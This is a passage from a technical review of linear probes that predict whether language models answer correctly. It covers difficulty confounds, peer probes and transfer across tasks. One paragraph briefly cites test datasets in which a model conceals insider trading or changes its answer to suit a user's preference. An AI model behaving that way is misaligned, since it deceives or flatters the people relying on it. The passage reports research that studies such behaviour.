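Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models, but they used different questions for each label, and the GSM8K scores measure difficulty for a pool of other models, not the one they probed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) fixed both problems by using the same AMC questions to probe for the human difficulty score and for the share of the model's own sampled answers that were right. The table gives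 Spearman correlations for the probe and for a text-only baseline that uses word frequencies.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, text | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
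| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Noise explains part of the gap between the two labels. The human scores come from large numbers of students, while GPT-OSS's success rates come from five samples per question. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from five samples has a standard deviation of 0.22. Questions that a model almost always solves are also hard to rank because their success rates are nearly equal, and more reasoning creates more of these questions. So the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 may reflect the labels more than the hidden states. The Qwen models' rates come from 50 samples, which cuts the standard deviation to 0.07, too little to explain a gap of more than 0.2. Their success seems harder to predict than the human scores, since the text baseline drops by about as much as the probe.

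The probe for GPT-OSS's own success partly tracked how difficult questions were for humans. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, it still predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer that the model encodes a notion of difficulty specific to itself. The result doesn't establish this, because language models may share difficulties that students don't have, such as a problem that depends on a missing diagram. Another model's hidden states could encode those difficulties just as well, and the study did not test any other model's hidden states.

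In Di Cicco's programming result, the probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two Qwen coding models on the same benchmark. Their probes scored 0.90 and 0.91, prompt length scored 0.61 and 0.64, and word frequencies scored 0.84 and 0.86, so the better text baseline removed most of the probe's lead. Their study predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Di Cicco's.

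Difficulty can also look like retained knowledge when researchers compare a model before and after tuning. Lugoloobi and Russell refitted their probes at every checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run that raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while the probes for leaderboard-based scores lost up to half their performance in early and middle layers. A correctness probe that mostly detects human-like difficulty would therefore keep its AUROC through this kind of training, whatever happened to the model's estimate of its own reliability.

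### Comparing answers to the same question

The most direct way to hold difficulty fixed is to compare answers to the same question. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions that drew both right and wrong answers, and measures how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. The question's topic, wording and difficulty are the same for both answers, so they can't help the probe beat the 50% expected by chance.

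This control has two limits. A probe at the last token of the prompt gives the same output for every sample, because it reads the hidden state before sampling starts, so the test works only for probes that read generated tokens. The control also removes part of what the retained-calibration claim is about, because whether a model learned a certain fact in pretraining is the same for all its answers to a question about that fact. A score above 50% shows that the probe detects something about the particular attempt, but a score of 50% would not show that it detects nothing about the model's knowledge.

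*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies the test to a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token. The model answered 1,164 logic puzzles. The probe's input was the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens, and the test covered only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

Across questions, a baseline that included features of the puzzle predicted correctness about as well as the probe. The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote had an AUROC of 0.530, while the hidden states had 0.683. Adding six facts about the puzzle to the confidence baseline, such as the number of proof steps it needs, raised its AUROC to 0.681. Adding the hidden states to that raised it to 0.734, but the 95% interval for this last increase, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

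The probe still tended to score right answers above wrong answers to the same question, so it was detecting more than difficulty. The right answer scored higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%, compared with 52% for the baseline with the six facts. Across all 237 pairs, each scored by a probe that had not seen the question in training, the figure was 71%.

The probe may have been detecting haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those 185 pairs, but in only 52% of the other 52. In nearly every case the conclusion came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe wasn't detecting the conclusion itself. The opening of the reasoning apparently contains signs that the model is about to conclude too soon, and these signs are visible in the text. A word-frequency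 classifier reading the same 48 tokens scored the right answer higher in 76% of all pairs, compared with 71% for the probe.

The timing analysis came after the main result, and 52 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate signal among them. Two other tests are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it. On GSM8K, where timing barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On a related checkpoint of the looped model, the probe did so in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%).

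### Peer probes

A probe that uses only the question needs a different control, the peer probe. This is trained to predict whether the target model answers correctly, but from another model's hidden states. Seo and colleagues made a similar comparison with sBERT, but sBERT is tiny. A peer of the target's size should encode difficulty about as finely as the target does.

Shared difficulty would also explain the Mistral-7B result in *The Alignment Paradox*, where the base model's hidden states, apparently used as a peer's, predicted correctness about as well as the tuned model's own.

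Comparing one model with one peer can mislead, because the model with richer representations may predict everybody better, itself included. Testing both models as predictors and as targets solves this. Writing A→B for the performance of model A's predictor on model B's answers, the average own-model advantage is

½ [(A→A − B→A) + (B→B − A→B)].

If A is simply the better predictor, it gains as much in the first bracket as it loses in the second.

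*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on MMLU with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Its predictors are fine-tuned language models, not linear probes. Each model was trained with LoRA on about 10,000 questions to predict "yes" or "no" for whether a named model would answer correctly, and the probability of "yes" was used as the prediction. One version of the predictor was given only the question, and another was also given the target model's full response. The table gives the AUROC.

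| Predictor | Qwen's answers, question only | Llama's answers, question only | Qwen's answers, response shown | Llama's answers, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

The paper's headline result is that, from the question alone, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Always predicting success would do about as well, since Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so these accuracies are weak evidence. The AUROCs of 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen are better evidence, and they also show that Qwen predicts Llama's correctness about as well as Llama does.

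When the predictors were given only the question, the own-model advantage averaged ½ (0.031 − 0.006), or about 0.01. That is within the variation between training runs. For example, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.719 in one table and 0.730 in another for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicting its own correctness. When the predictors were also given the response, the advantage was slightly negative. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly and so can grade Llama's responses.

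Fine-tuning might have overwritten a model's access to its own knowledge. To check, Xiao and colleagues tested five smaller models without fine-tuning, having each predict the correctness of all five models' answers. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model predicted itself and 0.694 when it predicted another. Both averages weight every model equally as predictor and as target, so differences in model strength cancel out. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, including itself, but it predicted itself less accurately than it predicted the other four.

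Records of other models' results can even substitute for records of the target model's own. The team trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on responses from eight models, then tested it on a ninth, Phi-3-mini. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's responses. The general predictor had seen about eight times as much data, and both predictors saw the response they were judging, so some of their performance comes from ordinary grading. But the general predictor had no record of Phi-3-mini's strengths.

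This evidence applies to linear probes only indirectly. A model fine-tuned to predict itself starts from the same hidden states that a probe would read. If those states held a large, linearly decodable signal specific to that model, it should have learned to use the signal after training on 10,000 labelled questions. A small signal could still have been indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

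In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with linear probes on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5). They also trained probes on the hidden states of a text-embedding model of similar size. The probes read the last token of the question at every fifth layer, and the results are averages over those layers. On three sets of factual questions, probes on Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states predicted each model's correctness no better than the best probe on another model's states. Gemma's own probe led by about 0.02 AUROC, but Gemma's hidden states were also generally the best for predicting the other models' correctness. On two sets of mathematics problems, no model's own probe was ahead.

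For factual questions, much of the signal that models share appears to be how familiar the names are. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a bare list of its names and nouns and refitted the probes on each model's own hidden states. The refitted probes recovered 54% of the original probe's margin over chance on Mintaka and about 74% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they performed at chance, because a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard the problem is.

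### Questions on which two models differ

A tie between an own probe and a peer probe does not prove that the hidden states hold nothing model-specific. Ashuach and colleagues write the hidden state for a question as

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private,

where ⊕ means that the state combines both parts. The public part covers features of the question that any model can encode, such as its topic and the people it names. The private part covers what happened inside this model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. These correspond to question-side and model-side information. The trouble is that the peer has a private part too, and when two models succeed and fail on the same questions, the peer's private part predicts the target's results.

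Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If two models each got 60% right and their errors were independent, this would happen on only 52% of questions.

A small example shows how this hides a signal. Two models answer 1,000 questions, and on 800 of them both are right or both are wrong. The only information in each model's hidden state is a private signal that predicts with 70% accuracy whether that model will be right. The own probe reads the target's signal. The peer probe reads the peer's signal, which is usually right about the target on those 800 questions and usually wrong on the other 200.

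| Probe | 800 questions where the models agree | 200 where they differ | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own probe | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Peer probe | 70% | 30% | 62% |

The two probes are 40 points apart on questions where the models differ but only 8 points apart overall, because those questions are a fifth of the test. If the peer's hidden state also encoded difficulty well enough to raise its probe's overall score by 8 points, the two probes would tie on the full test, even though the target's hidden state held information about the target.

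So Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions, then evaluated them only on those where the target and peer had opposite results. They did not retrain the probes on this subset because the target is right on it exactly when the peer is wrong. A retrained peer probe could learn to detect when the peer is right and predict the opposite for the target. In the example, it would score 70%, the same as the own probe, using only the peer's knowledge of itself.

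The subset has another attraction, which follows from the IRT formula. If two models of ability a_T and a_P answer independently once difficulty is fixed, then

P(target right | exactly one is right) = e^(a_T − δ) / (e^(a_T − δ) + e^(a_P − δ)) = sigmoid(a_T − a_P).

Difficulty cancels out on these questions, so a probe that detected only difficulty (δ) would have an AUROC of 0.5 on them, however well it did on the full set.

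The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Question set | All: Gemma | All: Llama | All: Qwen | Differ: Gemma | Differ: Llama | Differ: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.002 | −0.005 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
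| HotpotQA | 0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.035 | 0.012 | −0.060 |

On the questions where the models differ, the own probe outperforms the peer probe in all nine factual comparisons, each by a statistically significant margin. The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. The difference in AUROC is 0.015 to 0.034.

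The probes' absolute scores can be calculated from these percentages. For Gemma on the TriviaQA questions where the models differ, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the peer probe's remaining distance to a perfect score of 1. That distance is therefore 0.50, so the peer probe scores 0.50 and Gemma's own probe scores 0.53. On the full TriviaQA set, the same calculation gives 0.73 and 0.75. Across the nine factual comparisons, the own probes score between about 0.50 and 0.57 where the models differ. Nearly all of their discrimination on the full sets therefore came from difficulty that the models share.

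Averaging over layers understates the signal somewhat. The own probe's lead was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which is consistent with a model retrieving facts as it processes the question. In a rerun that used each probe's best layer and added Qwen3-32B as a fourth model, the largest lead was 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA, where Gemma's own probe still scored only about 0.56. Against this stronger set of peers, the layer-averaged leads of Gemma and Qwen2.5 on Mintaka were no longer statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's own probe had a small lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and none on Mintaka.

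The null result for mathematics rests mainly on MATH, where each pair of models differed on 2,500 to 3,000 problems. On GSM1K, each pair differed on only 142 to 216, and adding Qwen3-32B as a peer moved Qwen2.5's figure from −0.060 to −0.173. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a mathematics problem determines its difficulty for every model. Another possible reason for the null result is that the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question. A model can retrieve a fact by then, but it has hardly begun to work on a mathematics problem, so whatever decides the outcome may come later. Under either explanation, the result weakens the claim that models encode how difficult a mathematics problem is for them in particular. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied different models, but the success rates they decoded could reflect a difficulty common to language models.

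### Whether the subset is a fair sample

Keeping only the questions on which two models differ removes the easiest and hardest ones, and a probe trained on the full range might behave differently on the rest. Ashuach and colleagues reply that a harder sample would reduce both probes' performance equally, whereas the peer probes' performance fell more.

This reply doesn't account for the selection, which depends on whether the peer was right and so puts the peer probe at a disadvantage by design. Suppose that in the example the target's hidden state contained no private signal, so that its own probe was right 50% of the time on any set of questions. The peer probe would be right 62% of the time on the full set but only 30% of the time where the models differ. On those questions the own probe would seem to have a 20-point advantage while detecting nothing. The only private information in this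 case would be the peer's information about the peer. The own probe leads for all three models, each of which serves as both target and peer, so at least some of the hidden states probably contain private information, but these leads don't show how much any one of them contains.

Difficulty may not cancel exactly either. Where Llama differs from its peers on MATH, the published percentages imply that Llama's own probe and the best peer probe both score just under 0.4, well below chance. Difficulty probably misleads the probes there, which could happen if Llama's few wins over a stronger model tended to fall on hard problems and its losses on ordinary ones. In such a sample, a probe does worse when its hidden state encodes difficulty more sharply, so Llama's own probe could also lead because its hidden state encodes difficulty less sharply. The factual sets show little sign of this, since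 the best peer probes score between about 0.48 and 0.56.

An own probe's AUROC on the subset is therefore more informative than its lead over a peer probe. The highest AUROCs, about 0.57, show that the own probe detects some difference between the model and its peer. But the best peer probes reach 0.55 or 0.56 in the same comparisons, so most of that information is available from outside the model. The probes might be detecting subjects in which one model is stronger, which any probe can learn from the target's record.

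Testing on all the questions would avoid the selection. The researcher fits one classifier to the hidden states of several peers and a second to those states plus the target's, then compares the two classifiers on held-out questions. Any improvement in the second comes from information that the first could not extract from the peers. The improvement will be small when the models mostly agree, as the example shows, so the test needs many questions.

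A probe may detect a signal that belongs to the model but isn't correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether a response is correct from whether the model judges it correct. The two usually coincide, so a probe trained on correctness labels could be tracking either. Lu therefore built cases where they conflict, using four instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. When the model's judgement was confident, probes trained on correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model judged correct than to right answers it judged wrong. Such a probe would pass a peer comparison, because the judgement is the model's own, and it would be most misleading on the confident errors that the retained-calibration claim is meant to address.

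## Testing the probe on new tasks and subjects

A probe can beat every text-only baseline on one dataset and still depend on something specific to that dataset. The retained-calibration claim is about an aligned model's uncertainty in general, so a probe that works only on trivia supports a much narrower claim. Transfer tests, which apply the probe to new tasks and subjects, help determine how narrow the claim has to be.

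### Setting up a transfer test

A researcher trains a probe on a source dataset S and applies it to a target dataset T. Let ST be its AUROC on the target and SS its AUROC on held-out questions from the source. A second probe, trained and tested on the target, has an AUROC of TT. Two differences measure the loss:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Suppose SS is 0.85, ST is 0.64 and TT is 0.65. The target drop (TT − ST) is 0.01, so the transferred probe does almost as well as one trained on the target. The source drop (SS − ST) is 0.21, mostly because correctness is harder to predict on the target. The target drop is therefore the better measure for a single pair. Averaged over every ordered pair in a set of datasets, the two drops are equal, because each dataset serves equally often as source and as target.

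Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, ran this test on Gemma-3-4B, with probes that read the last token of the prompt and predict whether the coming answer will be wrong. On nine medical datasets, AUROC averaged 0.624 when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 0.558 when they were tested on a different one. On five reading-comprehension datasets, where the model answers from a passage in the prompt, the average fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Across the 72 pairs of different medical datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.378 to 0.808, and in 23 pairs the transferred probe did at least as well as the probe trained on the target dataset.

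A probe transferred from other datasets sometimes outperforms the target dataset's own probe only because the target's probe is poor. On iCliniq, a set of patients' questions to doctors, the dataset's own probe had an AUROC of 0.479, while a probe trained on the other eight medical datasets had an AUROC of 0.833. Only 8 of Gemma's 130 test answers were wrong, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, which makes iCliniq's own probe a very unreliable baseline.

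The text-only baseline should also be trained on the source and tested on the target, because its shortcuts may not transfer either. Overlap between datasets can make a probe seem to transfer better than it does. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-duplicate questions shared by two of their medical exam sets, some of them in the training data of one and the test data of the other. Holding out both sets together barely changed the average, so the overlap had little effect in that case.

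Finally, researchers must choose the layer without using the target's labels. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although its probes detect unanswerable questions rather than wrong answers. By a rule set in advance, it counted transfer as failed if AUROC across datasets averaged 0.65 or less, or fell by at least 0.20. Transfer failed in four of six models when the paper used the layer that worked best on average across the four main datasets, and in all six when it chose the layer from the training dataset alone.

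### Transfer within a skill

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. The datasets included trivia, film roles, mathematics, the sentiment of reviews, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The probes could read the tokens that hold the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes at these tokens did well on their own datasets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 at the end of the question.

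Orgad and colleagues scored transfer across datasets as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so that a reversed signal would also count. This score can't fall below 0.5, and sampling noise alone pushes it higher. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, a useless probe would average about 0.53. Most of the reported scores were above 0.5, but that doesn't by itself show a general signal. A user also couldn't rely on a reversed signal without already knowing it was reversed. Jafar and colleagues credit Evan Duan with a better baseline, the performance of random directions in the same hidden states.

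Even with this generous score, the transferred probes rarely beat the model's own output probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly between datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles, which all require factual recall, and among three datasets that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. Their results support this more strongly because they used the combination of layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which should have made transfer easier.

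In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked why probes fail to transfer. They used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA for general facts, SQuAD for reading comprehension, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for arithmetic word problems. Another language model graded the answers. For their main results, they trained logistic regressions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's last layer, at the token that ends the answer. They found similar patterns in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred among the three factual datasets, but mostly failed between those and biology or mathematics.

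They then compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7, while most pairs were below 0.5. More similar probes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. "Orthogonal" in the paper's title is a loose description, though. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. A similarity of 0.3 would count as low in this study and yet lie far outside what chance produces.

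A second comparison used sparse probes, which replace the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on their absolute values, λ Σ |w_j|. This sets most weights to exactly zero without reducing AUROC, so each probe uses only a short list of activations. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their activations, while most pairs shared less than 15%. A small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two probes detect different signals, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Fitting two sparse probes to separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal is identical.

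Azizian and colleagues also tried to repair the failure. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. Next, they fitted a probe to the target's own labels but allowed it only to combine the other six,

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

and this probe also fell short of an unrestricted one. So the target's direction was not a blend of the others. A more flexible design, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them for each answer, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. That held even when the authors tuned its settings on the target task. A plot of the hidden states suggests a reason: they form a separate cluster for each kind of task, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small beside the distance between clusters.

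Failed transfer also makes methods for limiting errors less reliable. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the threshold for accepting an answer, so that no more than a chosen share of wrong answers are accepted. This guarantee depends on new questions resembling those examples. Azizian and colleagues set the limit at 30% and tested on an unseen task. The standard method accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but at least 47% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter variant met the limit more reliably but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

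### From trivia to other knowledge, but not to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found more encouraging results with a simpler probe. Its direction is the average hidden state at the end of TriviaQA questions that a model went on to answer correctly, minus the average for those it got wrong. They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions reserved for that purpose, so labels from the target tasks did not influence the choice. They tested the direction in six models on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won an Olympic event, and on simple sums and GSM8K.

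Their text-only baselines were classifiers trained on question embeddings, vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the better of these classifiers slightly outperformed the direction. On new data the order reversed. The direction's lead over the best baseline, which was sometimes the model's stated confidence, was:

| Target | Lead in AUROC over the best baseline |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.05 to 0.18 |
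| Notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Olympic medals | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| GSM8K | none; every method was near chance |

On TriviaQA alone, the probe would not have beaten the text-only baseline, even though it detected a signal that generalized beyond that dataset. So testing on one dataset can underestimate or overestimate a probe.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the result as evidence of a self-competence signal that the question's wording does not contain. A simpler explanation is that the probe tracks familiarity, meaning how often a name appeared in the model's training data. Such a probe would work on trivia, cities and notable people, and a text embedding may not record how common a name is. Ashuach and colleagues recovered most of a probe's margin on several factual datasets from the names and nouns alone. Simple arithmetic also fits this explanation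 if large numbers are both rarer and harder to add. GSM8K problems use ordinary words and small numbers, so familiarity would not predict reasoning mistakes there. A peer probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on the same targets would help distinguish these explanations, because much the same names should be common in another model's training data.

Probes can predict success in mathematics, despite the failure on GSM8K. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model would reach the right answer, and used them to decide when to abandon a problem. A probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Performance dropped slightly more in the other direction. This fits the pattern in Orgad's study, where probes transferred between tasks that require the same skill but not between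 tasks that require different ones.

### Whether failed transfer rules out a general direction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer. A probe trained on one domain may miss it, because a domain-specific direction may separate the training examples just as well. They propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one.

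A probe can fail on a new task even when a different set of weights would work on both tasks. Suppose a probe reads two activations. In trivia, the first is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, while the second stays close to 0. In arithmetic, they swap roles. A probe trained on trivia learns the weights w = (1, 0), which are useless in arithmetic, although w = (1, 1) would separate right from wrong answers in both tasks.

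Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and true or false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. It also transferred to some tests of deception in which the model wrote its own responses, such as concealing insider trading. These probes barely beat chance on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model replaced its original answer to a science question with the one a user preferred. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the authors counted true statements as lies. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

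To explain which pairs transfer, Ying and colleagues replace plain cosine similarity with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Plain cosine gives all 8,192 dimensions equal weight, although most of the variation in their data lies in fewer than 100. Two probes may differ greatly along a dimension in which the hidden states hardly vary, and this difference has almost no effect on their scores. In the example above, (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a plain cosine of 0.71, but in trivia they give nearly identical scores and their Mahalanobis cosine is close to 1.

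The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator in the formula is the covariance of those scores and the square roots are their standard deviations. Across pairs of datasets, it predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine, where R² is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for.

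Such a close fit is less surprising once the measure is a correlation. Each dataset's own probe had an AUROC above 0.95, so its scores nearly stand in for the labels, and a probe that agrees with it must rank the answers well. Suppose that the target's own scores match the labels exactly, that right and wrong answers are equally common, and that the transferred scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group. Then a correlation ρ gives

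AUROC = Φ(√2 · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)),

with Φ again the standard normal distribution function. Correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95, which is close to a straight line.

The measure can explain transfer after the fact, but it can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled task because it requires a probe trained on that task. It does show why near-orthogonal probe directions, such as those *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports for factual, domain-specific and calibration-oriented tasks, are poor evidence about transfer unless the comparison accounts for how the data vary. Transfer between two tasks is also often better one way than the other, which plain cosine can't reflect because it is symmetric. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes that predicted the outcome of a model's check of its own answer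 reached 0.934 when trained on natural language inference and tested on TriviaQA, but only 0.587 in the reverse case. The Mahalanobis version of cosine can differ between the two cases because it uses the target task's covariance.

The joint probe is harder to interpret. In the example, (1, 1) is the sum of the two task-specific directions, and it would fail on a third task that relied on a third activation. Many such sums are possible in a space with thousands of dimensions. The dataset with the dishonest prompt is a reason to suspect that the joint probe is one of them. The probe had to score a true statement as honest in the ordinary domains and as a lie under that prompt, so it can't have been tracking literal truth. It may have been tracking whether the model was doing what the user expected, or combining separate detectors for different kinds of prompt. Ying and colleagues raise the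 possibility that universal directions are superpositions of domain-specific ones.

Azizian and colleagues report a similar result. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven specialised probes, and adding the specialised probes' weights worked about as well. They attribute this to orthogonality, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere when added. But directions that overlapped and agreed would reinforce one another, so the result does not support their account over Ying's. Leaving a whole task out of training does distinguish a general direction from a sum of specific ones. When Azizian and colleagues did that, performance dropped substantially.

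Ying and colleagues also searched for directions at the general and domain-specific ends of their spectrum. To find general directions, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also did well. After removing these shared directions, they trained probes on single domains, which still worked on their own domain but fell to near chance on others. This is good evidence for domain-specific directions. The evidence for general ones has the weakness already described, since each direction came from training on every domain in the test.

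### Training on many datasets

If probes generalize poorly because their training data are narrow, more varied data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 49 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82.3% accurate there but only 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA produced nearly the same drop, from 79.5% to 56.5%, so the failure wasn't due to the probe's simplicity. Training the probe on the other 41 datasets raised its accuracy on the same eight to about 70%, even though those eight came from three kinds of task absent from training. The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

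For many datasets, including TriviaQA, the right answers came from the answer key, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. A probe could therefore learn to recognize features common to GPT-4-turbo's made-up answers, and adding more datasets built the same way would reinforce this shortcut. A text-only classifier trained on the same 41 datasets would show how much of the 70% this shortcut accounts for.

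Jafar and colleagues pooled datasets of the model's own answers and included a word-frequency baseline. For each medical dataset, they trained a probe on the other eight. Average AUROC was 0.627, compared with 0.558 for single-source transfer and 0.637 for probes trained on the target. For reading comprehension, the pooled probe scored 0.763 and the target-trained one 0.759. Pooled probes therefore did about as well as target-trained ones, although the medical probe also had about eight times as much training data as a probe trained on one dataset. The word-frequency baseline scored 0.582 on the medical datasets and 0.547 on reading comprehension. The probe's 0.045 lead on the medical datasets has a 95% interval that includes zero, so the full hidden state clearly added information beyond the text's word frequencies only on reading comprehension.

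The medical AUROC rose to 0.689 when the probe used only 250 of Gemma's 2,560 activations, selected for how consistently they separated right from wrong answers across datasets. But 250 randomly chosen activations gave 0.678, so nearly all of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit. The full-sized pooled probes had all ended up with the strongest penalty tested, and an even stronger one might have had the same effect. Other transfer studies have the same problem when they tune the penalty on the source data, because the best setting there may be too weak for a new dataset. Researchers should try smaller and more heavily penalised probes before concluding that a signal doesn't transfer.

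Pooling datasets did not help probes transfer between the two kinds of task. Probes trained on all nine medical datasets averaged 0.500 on reading comprehension, and transfer in the other direction averaged 0.489. The medical questions rely on what the model remembers, and another language model graded the answers. The reading questions come with a passage, and an automatic rule graded the answers by word overlap. The experiment can't show whether the difference in subject, the passage or the grading method matters.

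In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven benchmarks, grouped into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Raw hidden states were among the best inputs when training and test data came from the same benchmark. Their advantage shrank when the probe was tested on a different benchmark of the same type, and shrank further on a different type. Some heavily compressed inputs transferred better. One of these, Internal Variance, consists of three numbers: two measures of how the hidden states differ between layers, and the entropy of the output probabilities. These give a probe little information about the topic or the benchmark. More flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

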